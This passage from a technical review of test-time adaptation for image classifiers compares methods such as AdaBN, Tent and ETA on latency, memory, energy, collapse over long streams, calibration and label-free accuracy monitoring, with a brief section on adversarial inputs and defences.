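The difference comes almost entirely from how the two papers score missed batches. Alfarra and colleagues assume that a second copy of the model can predict them without taking extra time, whereas Sreeram and colleagues count them as lost. In an appendix, Alfarra and colleagues repeat their test with a single model, using random guesses for batches that arrive while it is busy. Tent's error then rises to 87.0% and EATA's to 85.3%, both worse than the frozen model's 82.0%, while AdaBN stays at 68.5%. Tent's accuracy is therefore 13.0%, close to the 13.1% that Sreeram and colleagues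 get when they remove their buffer.

Assuming a second copy of the model is reasonable for a city that sends its video to a data centre, where one GPU can predict while another learns and periodically sends it the updated parameters. But the city has to pay for the second GPU, because two copies on one busy processor would slow each other down. Alfarra and colleagues do not include this cost in their scores.

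A drone or a small computer beside a camera is more likely to have a single model and a single processor, so the stricter assumption fits it better. Even on these devices, a missed batch may matter less in practice than it does to the score. Consecutive frames of a quiet street are almost identical, so an earlier prediction may still be right for a skipped frame. Earlier predictions can't be reused this way on ImageNet-C, because its photographs are shuffled. But if each of a drone's images shows different buildings, a missed image leaves a gap in the map.

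### Converting time into cameras

Sreeram and colleagues convert these timings into the number of cameras one computer can handle. At full load, the frozen ResNet-50 processes 64 images every 39.9 milliseconds, or 1,604 per second, which is enough for 53 cameras at 30 frames per second. With 13 cameras, batches arrive a quarter as often, so the computer has four times as long to process each one.

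The table shows the share of all ImageNet-C images classified correctly at five levels of load. Sreeram and colleagues give the camera counts for full and quarter load, and the other counts follow from the same arithmetic.

| Load | Cameras | Frozen model | AdaBN | ETA | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53 | 18.2% | 30.8% | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| 70% | 37 | 18.2% | 31.7% | 27.3% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 26 | 18.2% | 31.7% | 39.2% | 23.9% |
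| 35% | 18 | 18.2% | 31.7% | 48.4% | 34.3% |
| 25% | 13 | 18.2% | 31.7% | 48.4% | 48.9% |

ETA should overtake AdaBN at a load of about 60%. CMF has the best average accuracy without a time limit, but at half load it is still well behind AdaBN. A city that replaces AdaBN with ETA and reduces the load from 53 cameras per computer to 18 gains about 18 percentage points of accuracy, but needs roughly three computers instead of one to cover the same streets.

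Processing fewer frames may reduce the computation needed. At 10 frames per second instead of 30, the same computer could run ETA on all 53 cameras and keep up. This would be acceptable for counting parked cars but perhaps not for detecting a collision.

Another option is to update the model less often deliberately, since it does not need a new update for snow every 40 milliseconds. If ETA learned from one batch in ten and only predicted on the others, the average time per batch would be about 47 milliseconds, fast enough for 45 cameras if a few batches could wait in memory. Neither study tests ETA on this schedule, but SAR adapted to about one batch in eight under the main protocol of Alfarra and colleagues, and its error was still 5 points lower than AdaBN's, so occasional updates can keep a useful part of the benefit.

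### When late predictions lose value

In many applications, a late prediction is still worth something. Sreeram and colleagues use the example of a phone that labels photographs while its owner uploads them. Their setting for this case processes every batch but reduces the credit for a correct answer as the delay grows:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \kappa_i, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{1}{1 + d_i/(T - \lambda)}$$

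For batch $i$, $a_i$ is the accuracy and $d_i$ is the delay beyond the frozen model's processing time, $\lambda = 39.9$ milliseconds. The threshold $T$ is the total waiting time at which a prediction loses half its value.

With a threshold of 50 milliseconds, ETA's delay of about 58 milliseconds gives $\kappa = 1/(1 + 58/10.1)$, or 0.15. Multiplying its accuracy of 48.4% by $\kappa$ reduces it to 7.2%. AdaBN's delay is only about a millisecond, so its accuracy falls from 31.7% to 28.4%. With a threshold of 200 milliseconds, ETA scores higher, at 35.5% compared with 31.5% for AdaBN.

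With the 50-millisecond threshold, a 10-millisecond delay halves a prediction's value. That seems too strict for a person looking at photographs, though it could suit a machine that acts on the predictions. The calculation also assumes that the next request arrives as soon as the previous answer appears. If the user looks at each result for a second, ETA can finish learning during the pause, and the next answer will be only about a millisecond late.

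### Adapting within a total budget

A battery-powered device may not need each prediction by a fixed time, but can afford only so much extra computation in total. In *Tempora*'s third setting, the model adapts until its adaptation overhead reaches a budget $B$. It then stops learning and only predicts. If $\beta$ is the share of batches before this point, the score is

$$U = \beta\,\bar a_{\text{adapting}} + (1-\beta)\,\bar a_{\text{after}}$$

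where the two accuracies are those before and after the updates stop. For comparison, the frozen model needs about 31 seconds to process all the batches for one corruption.

With a budget of one second, ETA adapts to about 18 of the 781 batches, on which its accuracy is 33.4%. Once the updates stop, its accuracy falls to 0.1%, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes. Tent, DeYO (a relative of ETA that replaces one of its two filters), CMF and SAR also fall to 0.1%. SHOT-IM is the only method with a backward pass that avoids this, scoring 32.2% after the updates stop. AdaBN never uses up the budget and scores 31.7%.

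The cause is the normalisation statistics. While a method such as ETA is adapting, it recomputes them for each batch, so it does not need stored values. When the updates stop, the model switches to a running average. This average is unreliable because these methods discard the averages from the training images at the start and build the replacement from too few batches. SHOT-IM starts from the original averages instead.

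Sreeram and colleagues confirmed this by swapping how the two methods treat the statistics. On images with altered brightness, ETA's overall score rose from 1.6% to 66.5% when it kept the original averages. SHOT-IM's score fell from 65.7% to 1.6% when it discarded them and trained only the normalisation layers.

The software's default settings may explain why 18 batches are not enough. In PyTorch, which the study used, running averages normally start from placeholder values, and each batch moves them a tenth of the way towards its own statistics. If the study kept these defaults, the placeholders still had about 15% of the weight after 18 batches, 2.5% after 35 and less than 0.1% after 70. ETA can process roughly 18, 35 and 70 batches with budgets of one, two and four seconds, and its overall scores are 0.9%, 1.7% and 29.2%. With eight seconds, it reaches 46.9%.

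An operator could easily miss this problem because accuracy looks normal until learning stops. Anyone who plans to adapt a model briefly and then fix its parameters should test it with the parameters fixed, and should keep the original statistics unless there is a good reason to discard them. Vision transformers normally have no such running averages. On the study's ViT-Base model, ETA scored 57.9% with a budget of 2.5 seconds, slightly above the frozen model's 55.5%.

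### How far these results apply

Both studies rely mainly on synthetic corruptions at their most severe level. The frozen ResNet-50 classifies only 18% of those images correctly, which leaves much room for improvement. Missed batches are a bigger disadvantage when the frozen model is better. A method with 46% availability at full load can score at most 46%, even if all its predictions are correct, so it cannot beat a frozen model that is right half the time. On ViT-Base, ETA scores 68.4% without a time limit but 28.8% at full load, where the frozen model scores 55.5% and NEO 59.2%. At half load, ETA leads with 62.3%.

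Natural shifts give less reason to spend time on adaptation. On ImageNet-V2, the collection of new photographs, the frozen ResNet-50 classifies 63.2% of images correctly. Without a time limit, none of the nine methods that Sreeram and colleagues tested improved on that by as much as 0.1 points. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, CMF raised accuracy from 36.2% to 46.0% without a time limit. At full load, CMF scored 11.4%, and NEO did best with 38.8%.

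The images in these tests also arrive in random order, whereas a camera records many similar images in a row. Alfarra and colleagues tried RoTTA, a method designed for such streams, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted pictures. RoTTA reduced the error from 43.5% to 26.5% when the stream paused for it to adapt, but raised the error to 49.0% when images kept arriving at a constant speed. RoTTA learns from a stored selection of recent images, which becomes less varied when the method skips batches.

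Both studies mostly use each method's default settings. Tent's error rose by 3.7 to 4.7 points in the constant-speed test at every learning rate Alfarra and colleagues tried. Better settings could improve accuracy but would not shorten a backward pass. The timings in milliseconds come mainly from one GPU and will differ on other hardware. Even the relative times vary. Alfarra and colleagues report an average $k$ of 8 for SAR, while Sreeram and colleagues measured SAR's processing time at 4.9 times the frozen model's.

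### Whether quick adaptation is achievable

Quick test-time adaptation is achievable on a desktop GPU, so Dymond's 2021 warning that the computation involved might rule it out was too pessimistic for this setting. AdaBN, which was already five years old when Dymond's survey appeared, adds about 2.4 milliseconds to a batch of 64 images, and Tent adds about 58. The frozen model takes about 30 seconds to process 50,000 images, and Tent takes about 76.

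The warning is more accurate for a computer that is already busy. At full load, most methods with a backward pass do worse than no adaptation unless a second processor takes over the predictions. In his smart-city example, Dymond suggests retraining because a lightweight system may lack the computing power to recognise every situation with a single model, but such a system also has little power to spare for retraining.

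Computing time matters much less when data arrive slowly. A window of EEG usually lasts several seconds, and Lee and colleagues measured a median adaptation time of less than half a microsecond per window for both Tent and T3A on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. There appears to be ample time to adapt, although they timed adaptation as a separate step before the final evaluation and did not test it on a live recording.

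Quick adaptation also depends on how many images a method needs before it helps. On its first 18 batches, ETA was right on 33.4% of images, hardly better than AdaBN's average of 31.7%. ETA came close to its best score with an eight-second budget, which let it learn from about 138 batches, or 8,800 images. A city's cameras can record that many in seconds, although many would be near-duplicates. A drone that takes one photograph every two seconds would need almost five hours to collect them, while the GPU would need about 13 seconds to process them. AdaBN could start with the first full batch of 64, after about two minutes of flight.

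## Memory, energy and hardware for adaptation on the device

Drones and street cameras rarely carry a desktop GPU. Their computers are slower, have a few gigabytes of memory shared by all their programs, and may run on a battery. An adaptation method fast enough on a desktop GPU can be too slow on these computers, run out of memory, or drain the battery before the job ends.

### Why learning needs more memory than predicting

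A frozen network can discard each layer's outputs, or activations, once later layers have used them. The backward pass needs many of them again. For example, the gradient for the scale $\gamma$ of a normalisation layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = \sum \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\hat x$$

where the sum covers every position in every image of the batch. The software therefore has to keep each normalised value $\hat x$, or the numbers needed to recompute it, until the backward pass reaches that layer. A rough estimate of the total memory in bytes is

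$$M \approx 4\,(P + bA)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the batch size and $A$ the number of activations kept per image. Each number takes 4 bytes in 32-bit arithmetic.

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, and its convolutions produce about 11 million numbers for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Ordinary training software keeps roughly two versions of each, one before normalisation and one after, so $A$ is about 22 million. A frozen model needs to hold only about 2.4 million at a time.

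| ResNet-50 | One image | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.11 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Prediction and a backward pass | 0.19 GB | 5.8 GB |

Tent adjusts less than 1% of the parameters but saves little of this memory, because those parameters are in normalisation layers throughout the network. Software that keeps only what Tent needs might halve the stored activations, but a batch of 64 would still take about 3 GB.

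Luo and colleagues measured peak memory for ViT-Base. With batches of 64, ELaTTA used 1,290 MB, while ROID, which trains the normalisation layers with a backward pass, used 10,866 MB. For a single image, ELaTTA used 696 MB, while MEMO, which learns from many copies of the image, used 8,632 MB. It is harder to explain why T3A, which has no backward pass, used 6,818 MB with batches of 64, or why SAR used less memory for 64 images than for one. The software probably affects these results as much as the method does, so an operator should measure the program that will run on the device.

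Smaller batches save memory, but many adaptation methods depend on large ones. Luo and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on paintings and adapted it to photographs, sketches and clip art. The frozen model's accuracy averaged 59.3%. SAR reached 60.4% with batches of 64 but only 4.6% with one image at a time. With a single image, the normalisation statistics in the network's last layers come from a grid of 49 positions. ELaTTA was much less sensitive to batch size, reaching 62.5% with batches of 64 and 61.1% with single images.

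Using a transformer avoids the problem with batch statistics, but learning from a single image is still risky. On ImageNet-C with ViT-Base, SAR still worked on single images, while the accuracy of CoTTA and ROID fell below 0.2%. Sreeram and colleagues mention *BoTTA*, a 2025 benchmark that covers limited data and changing streams, which small devices often face.

### Measurements on small computers

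In *AdaShadow*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024) timed EcoTTA, a method designed to save memory, on an NVIDIA Jetson NX, a small computer with its own GPU. The backward pass took more than half the total delay for all three networks they tried, partly because it has to fetch the stored activations from memory. EcoTTA then runs a second forward pass so that its predictions reflect the update it has just made. On one set of photographs, the whole process took 4.1 times as long as ordinary prediction.

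Avoiding the backward pass can make adaptation practical even without a GPU. Luo and colleagues ran ELaTTA with a batch size of one on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer, with 8 GB of memory. The main part of ViT-Base took 652 milliseconds per image, and ELaTTA's search took 87. Adaptation raised the total time per image, including image preparation, from 663 to 754 milliseconds, and raised peak memory by 28 MB to 1,109 MB. Accuracy was almost the same as on a GPU. The network itself is the main constraint, since the Pi can process only about 1.5 images per second even without adaptation.

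Sreeram and colleagues tested methods that learn from batches on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The frozen model takes about 487 milliseconds per batch on the Pi and 1.5 milliseconds on an RTX 4080. As in their GPU tests, they counted missed batches as wrong.

| Method | Accuracy without a time limit | Time spent learning per batch, Pi | Correct at full load, Pi | Correct at full load, GPU | Correct at quarter load, Pi |
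|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 61.3% | 0 | 61.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| AdaBN | 77.2% | 0 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Tent | 79.7% | 1,331 ms | 24.0% | 41.3% | 79.7% |
| SAR | 78.2% | 2,976 ms | 12.0% | 19.5% | 47.0% |

Tent's learning step takes about as long as an ordinary prediction on the GPU but 2.7 times as long on the Pi, partly because the software for backward passes is less optimised for CPUs. At full load on the Pi, Tent therefore processes 30% of the batches and SAR 15%. AdaBN gains almost 16 points over the frozen model at every load. Tent outperforms AdaBN only at quarter load, by 2.5 points.

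Dymond's warning about computational demands therefore applies more to a Raspberry Pi than to a desktop GPU, but only for methods with a backward pass. A city that wants to adapt its cameras on cheap hardware could start with AdaBN and would need a good reason to use a method that requires more computation.

### Energy

Few studies of adaptation measure energy directly, but it can be estimated from running time if the computer draws constant power. On that assumption, ELaTTA would add about 14% to the energy per image on the Pi, and Tent would use about 3.7 times as much energy per batch as the frozen ResNet-18.

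How much the extra energy for adaptation matters depends on what else uses the battery. If a drone's motors draw 150 watts and its computer draws 5, doubling the computer's power draw would shorten the flight by about 3%. For a solar-powered camera that spends most of its energy on computing, the same change would nearly halve the time it can run on a full battery.

Vivian White and Evan Shelhamer report direct measurements from *Green TTA*, an energy benchmark. Their work is so far a one-page workshop abstract in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (Ezeani, Friday and colleagues, 2026). They adapted a vision transformer to ImageNet-C in batches of 64 on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop GPU, so the results may not carry over to small devices.

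| Approach | Accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 55.52% | 0.0001 kWh |
| FOA | 57.88% | 0.0005 kWh |
| EATA | 65.83% | 0.0003 kWh |
| Fine-tuning on a small sample | 68.22% | 0.0008 kWh |

The fine-tuning sample was a tenth the size of the set the other methods adapted to. White and Shelhamer call the fine-tuned model an "oracle", which implies that it learned from correct labels. It beat EATA by 2.4 points but used nearly three times as much energy.

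However, the fine-tuned model can then run at the cost of a frozen one, whereas EATA keeps spending energy for as long as it adapts. If the new conditions last, the extra cost of fine-tuning pays for itself after about four times as many images as the test used:

$$\frac{0.0008}{0.0003 - 0.0001} = 4$$

The abstract rounds its energy figures to four decimal places, so the true answer could be between about three and eight. The calculation also leaves out the work of labelling the images. A small labelled sample may still be the better choice for a city facing several months of winter, but a drone team would seldom have time to collect one.

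### Ways to cut the cost

Updating fewer parameters does not reduce computation proportionally. Mohapatra and colleagues report that their method for wearable sensors updates 48% fewer parameters than EATA but needs only 9% fewer operations. The position of the updated layers matters more than their number. Fang and colleagues found that updating only the first layer of a network took about as long as updating the last four, because the gradient has to pass back through every later layer to reach the first. Updating only the last layers takes less computation, but it leaves the early ones unchanged even if the shift has distorted their outputs.

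*AdaShadow* selects the layers separately for each batch. It gives layer $l$ an importance $a_l$, which measures how far the layer's outputs have moved from their average in earlier environments. It then solves

$$\max_{s} \sum_l s_l a_l \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_{\text{forward}} + T_{\text{backward}}(s) + T_{\text{second forward}}(s) \le \sigma T$$

where $s_l$ is 1 if the method updates the layer and 0 if it does not, $T$ is the time for a full update and $\sigma$ is the fraction of it that the operator allows. On a Raspberry Pi, computing the importance scores for ResNet-50 took 0.11 seconds, compared with 2.98 seconds for an earlier method that used gradients. Fang and colleagues report that *AdaShadow* adapted 2 to 3.5 times faster than other test-time methods with comparable accuracy. One weakness is that a large change in a layer's outputs does not prove that updating the layer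 will help.

A device can also learn from only some of its batches. For Tent on the Pi, the average cost relative to the frozen model is

$$c = 1 + 2.74\,s$$

where $s$ is the share of batches it learns from. Learning from one batch in ten reduces the cost from 3.74 to 1.27. The model then follows sudden changes more slowly, and peak memory stays the same because the device still needs room for a full update.

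Learning for a while and then stopping is riskier. Sreeram and colleagues gave Tent 96 seconds to learn on the Pi, longer than the frozen model needs to process all the images for one corruption. Tent scored only 48.7%, below the frozen model's 61.3%. As in their GPU tests, the cause was unreliable normalisation statistics after learning stopped.

If the device adapts only when it detects a shift, the same formula applies, with $s$ as the share of batches that trigger an update. The detector itself uses resources and can miss a harmful shift. Mohapatra and colleagues instead use a detector to find suspect sensor signals by comparing each signal with statistics from clean data. Their method then drops a suspect signal or reduces its influence. Their model keeps learning even when the detector finds nothing wrong, so the detector does not save the resources that updates use.

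Gradient-free search reduces memory use, but it can take more time and energy than a backward pass. In the Green TTA results, FOA used more energy than EATA and was 8 points less accurate. On the Raspberry Pi, where one forward pass of ViT-Base takes 652 milliseconds, FOA's 28 passes would take roughly 18 seconds per image, and CAZO's 41 would take roughly 27.

ELaTTA avoids most of that overhead but can correct less. With batches of 64, CAZO was 3.7 points more accurate but used 1,763 MB of memory to ELaTTA's 1,290 MB. When Luo and colleagues increased ELaTTA's search rounds from eight to ten, its accuracy fell below the frozen model's because lower entropy no longer meant better predictions.

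### Adapting on the device or on a server

An operator can avoid most of these limits by sending images to a server. Whether that is faster depends mainly on the connection. If an image has size $S$ and the device needs time $t$ to process it, uploading takes less time than processing when the bandwidth $R$ satisfies

$$R > \frac{S}{t}$$

ELaTTA needs 754 milliseconds on the Pi, so the threshold for a 500-kilobyte (4-megabit) photograph is about 5.3 megabits per second. Network delay and server processing time raise it somewhat. Compressing the photograph to 50 kilobytes would lower it to about 0.5 megabits per second but could lose small details.

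Some tasks leave too little time to send data to a server and wait for the result. Fang and colleagues give the example of a car camera that records 60 frames per second, which leaves less than 17 milliseconds to process each frame. A round trip over a mobile network can easily take longer.

Sending images also uses the battery. If the radio draws power $P_r$ and processing draws $P_c$, uploading takes less of the device's energy when

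$$P_r\,\frac{S}{R} < P_c\,t$$

If the radio draws 2 watts and the processor 5, processing the photograph on the Pi takes about 3.8 joules, while uploading it takes 0.4 joules at 20 megabits per second or 8 joules at 1 megabit per second. A camera with a good connection therefore saves battery by using a server, but a drone with a weak signal uses less energy if it processes its own images.

Privacy rules can forbid sending images to a server even when the connection is good. Fang and colleagues note that some cities restrict streaming to the cloud. Cameras under such restrictions could still share normalisation statistics. A full set of means and variances for ResNet-50 takes about 0.2 MB, and averaging the sets from many cameras would make the statistics more representative.

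Where the operator may send some images to a server, the device can predict with its current model and upload a small sample of images, which the server uses to adapt the model. If the server changes only the normalisation layers, it sends back about 0.4 MB for a ResNet-50, which takes less than 0.2 seconds at 20 megabits per second. The device never needs memory for a backward pass, and engineers can compare the new version with the frozen model before the device uses it. This approach works well in a city where the weather changes over hours or days. It is less useful for a drone that loses its connection over the disaster area, because the drone must then adapt on board or keep using its current model.

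## Preventing and detecting harm from adaptation

A drone that adapts on board changes its model without an engineer checking each new version. If an update makes the model worse, the output still looks normal, and the next update starts from the damaged version. An operator therefore needs ways to limit the damage and to detect it without correct labels.

### Collapse over long streams

In most tests on ImageNet-C, researchers restore the original model after each kind of corruption, usually every 50,000 images. A street camera at 24 frames per second records that many in 35 minutes. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images, or about three and a half days of such video. Each image has two overlapping corruptions, one fading while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. At the severities used, a frozen ResNet-50 stays about equally accurate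 throughout a stream, at roughly 34% on easy streams, 17% on medium ones and 2% on hard ones. So if an adapted model gets worse over time, harder images are unlikely to be the reason.

The table shows average accuracy on these streams. RDumb is the same as ETA, except that it restores the original parameters every 1,000 batches.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
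| AdaBN | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent and CoTTA score lower on average than the frozen model on all three kinds of stream, even though CoTTA resets a few parameters at every step. AdaBN avoids this kind of decline because it recomputes its statistics for every batch and carries nothing over. EATA's penalty against forgetting works well here but is less dependable with other networks. With a vision transformer on the medium streams, EATA scored 38.5%, below both the frozen model at 42.0% and RDumb at 50.2%.

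Resetting works because ETA learns quickly. It reaches its best accuracy after about 200 batches and then declines more slowly than it rose, so accuracy is poor for only a few batches after each reset. The exact interval matters little. On a separate test set, accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval from 500 to 2,000 batches, and fell to 42.1% only with resets every 125 batches. But resetting does not always prevent harm. With one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tried, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard streams, compared with 9.3% for the frozen model.

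Later work explains why a slowly updated teacher, the safeguard in CoTTA, does not prevent collapse. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write the teacher's parameters after $n$ updates as

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} = \alpha^n \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha^{n-i}\,\theta_{\text{student},i}$$

With the usual $\alpha = 0.999$, the original parameters $\theta_0$ have less than 1% of the weight after 5,000 updates. The rest comes from past students, whose mistakes the teacher passes on to the next student. Sójka and colleagues propose keeping the teacher's parameters fixed and taking the predictions from the student. When they used CoTTA's loss without its other safeguards, accuracy on the long streams was 1.6% with an averaged teacher and 27.2% with a fixed one, compared with 16.8% for the frozen model. On a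 single pass through ImageNet-C, the two kinds of teacher differed by only 1.5 points, so a short test would not have revealed the problem. A slower teacher, with $\alpha = 0.9999$, did better than the fixed one over 20 repetitions of the corruptions but much worse over 100.

A fixed reset schedule ignores whether the model needs a reset. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, look for a sign of trouble in the predictions, since a collapsing model assigns more and more images to a few classes. For each batch, they average the raw scores over the images, apply the softmax to get $\hat p$, and compute the concentration

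$$C = \sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

With ten classes, $C$ is −2.3 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all of them. On the hard streams, concentration and accuracy had a correlation of −0.88. The method resets the model when concentration rises above its own running average. It resets the layers nearest the output first, because errors from wrong pseudo-labels tend to start there, and resets more layers the further concentration exceeds the average.

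On the hard streams, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with this method. When Lim and colleagues made the length of each corruption unpredictable in one such stream, periodic resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their method raised it to 21.6%. They also reran EATA on the hard streams and got 0.8%, compared with the 8.7% that Press and colleagues report, which suggests that EATA's stability depends on details of the software or settings.

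Parameter size is a less useful sign. Press and colleagues found that minimising entropy makes the parameters grow continually, but that they grow dramatically only after accuracy has collapsed.

High concentration can also be genuine, as when every vehicle in view is a car. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, and extra resets improved accuracy in one of their tests. Their argument is reasonable for a busy camera network, which can relearn from 200 batches in seconds, but not for a drone that needs hours to collect as many images.

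### Runs of similar images and very small batches

Normalisation statistics can be misleading when a batch is very small or shows mostly one scene, such as a bus that stays in view or a street of collapsed buildings.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a shift moves a feature's mean by $\delta$ and the feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$. The frozen model's mean is then wrong by $\delta$. A mean recomputed from $n$ independent images removes the shift but has a typical sampling error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so recomputing gives a more accurate mean only if

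$$|\delta| > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

With 64 images, the shift has to exceed about an eighth of a standard deviation, and with four images it has to exceed half of one. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) reports the same pattern for the choice between leaving a model unchanged and recentring its features. Leaving it unchanged works better below a single critical shift, and recentring works better above it. The critical shift shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

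Consecutive frames are not independent, so they count for fewer images. If each pair of frames has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, a batch of 64 frames is worth about two, and the shift has to exceed 0.7 standard deviations before recomputing the mean helps.

Jhawar and Wang also found that rearranging a stream could change which method was best, even though summaries that ignored image order stayed the same. Two cameras can therefore record the same images over a day, in a different order, and need different methods, but an operator who keeps only daily totals could not tell the cameras apart.

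The remedies are to mix images from several cameras, give the training statistics more weight, or adapt to each image separately. RoTTA was designed for correlated streams but fails on long ones. In tests by Lim and colleagues, it scored 2.3% on the easy long streams, where the frozen model scored 33.9%.

Tasks with few classes are probably more vulnerable, and a traffic camera's task may have only ten. When Lim and colleagues made the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-C arrive unevenly, most methods lost less than half a point of accuracy. On another collection with only 109 classes, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on its first pass through four domains to 34.2% on its twentieth. They suspect that having fewer classes made collapse come sooner.

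Poor settings make all of this worse. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which introduced the TTAB benchmark, found that good settings are hard to choose even with labels, because each update changes the model that processes all later batches. A learning rate that looks best on early batches may cause a collapse later. The paper also found that existing methods perform poorly under label shift.

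*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compares ways to choose settings without target labels, such as picking those that give the lowest entropy. That rule can select a collapsed model, because such a model can have very low entropy. A safer approach is to replay a labelled stream from an earlier winter, in its original order and at its full length, and to choose a learning rate somewhat below the one that performs best.

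### Overconfidence after adaptation

Minimising entropy raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right, which can defeat the purpose of graceful degradation. Suppose a frozen model has an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%. After a few thousand updates, its confidence is 90% and its accuracy 64%. Accuracy has improved, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 5 points to 26, and the expected calibration error cannot be smaller than that gap. If the operator sends predictions below 70% confidence to a human reviewer, the reviewer will see fewer images, although more than a third of the predictions are still wrong.

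Accuracy gains can outweigh this effect, at least for a while. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured a version of the Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and calibration:

$$B = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(p_k - y_k\right)^2$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better: a prediction that is certain and wrong scores 1, and an even split between the correct class and one other scores 0.25. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually added noise to ImageNet photographs, Tent kept the average score below the frozen model's. The score passed their limit later with Tent, but it still did so under the heaviest noise. Because the Brier score combines the two properties, this result does not show that Tent improved calibration.

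A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 74% instead of 94%. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled images, but a value chosen before deployment becomes outdated as the updates sharpen the predictions.

Schirmer and colleagues avoid a similar problem by recomputing their confidence threshold after every update. They run the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Running those images would take about 0.6 seconds at the speed of the frozen ResNet-50 on the RTX 4080, roughly six times as long as a whole Tent step, so a busy system could do it only occasionally. The method also requires labelled source images, which a city that licenses its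 model may not have. Because the images come from the source, the new threshold corrects for changes in the model but not for overconfidence that the new domain causes.

COME, a 2025 method, changes the training objective with the aim of keeping the model from becoming more confident in wrong predictions. In tests by Lim and colleagues, COME raised EATA's accuracy from 41.6% to 45.1% on the 109-class collection. But ROID combined with COME had an accuracy of only 0.1% on the long streams, so changing the objective in this way evidently does not remove the need for resets.

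### Hostile inputs

An attacker who gives a frozen model a manipulated image can affect only the prediction for that image. If the model adapts, the image can also affect predictions for other images in the batch and, if the update persists, in later batches. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) demonstrates this risk and describes a trade-off between the usefulness of adaptation and its security.

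An attacker may need to control only a small part of the data. If a city pools one image from each of 64 cameras, someone who controls what three of them record supplies about 5% of the batch and affects the statistics applied to all 64. Public cameras are hard to protect because anyone can put a picture in front of them. Sharing statistics across a city makes batches more varied, but it also lets a compromised camera affect the others.

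Defences limit how much one image can affect the predictions for others. MEMO and the single-image form of ELaTTA start afresh for every image, so nothing carries over to the next. A city can adapt its model using only images from cameras it trusts, then use the adapted model on images from the others. It can also give the training statistics more weight. Counting them as 256 images instead of 16 cuts the weight of a batch of 64 from 80% to 20%. This reduces a hostile image's influence to a quarter, but weakens the correction for snow by the same factor. Resetting the parameters removes any damage that has accumulated in them.

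### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some failures give no obvious sign, so an operator would like to know the model's current accuracy. The simplest estimate is its average confidence, which is right only if the model is well calibrated. The difference of confidences corrects for miscalibration on the source:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T = \text{acc}_S - \left(\text{conf}_S - \text{conf}_T\right)$$

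If the model has 90% accuracy and 92% average confidence on source images, and its confidence falls to 80% on the target, the estimated target accuracy is 78%. If entropy minimisation then raises its confidence to 95%, the estimate becomes 93%, which is higher than the source accuracy. A third estimate, average threshold confidence, sets a threshold so that the share of source predictions with confidence above it equals the model's source accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target predictions above that threshold. Rising confidence would inflate this estimate in the same way.

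A model's confidence can be misleading even when the model is frozen. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on two groups of points, then rotated the points 2 degrees at a time. After 90 steps, the points had turned 180 degrees and many lay where the other class used to be, so a frozen classifier could be confident and wrong. The confidence-based estimates of performance missed most of the decline.

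Koebler and colleagues propose a method that follows the change in small steps. It matches each new set of inputs to the previous set, using the pairing that requires the least total movement, and passes the original labels along the chain. This works if nearby points in consecutive sets usually have similar labels, so it suits gradual change, such as a season changing over weeks, better than sudden change, such as a drone arriving at an unfamiliar coast. The worst-case error grows with every step, so the method also estimates its uncertainty and requests labels from a person when that uncertainty exceeds a limit.

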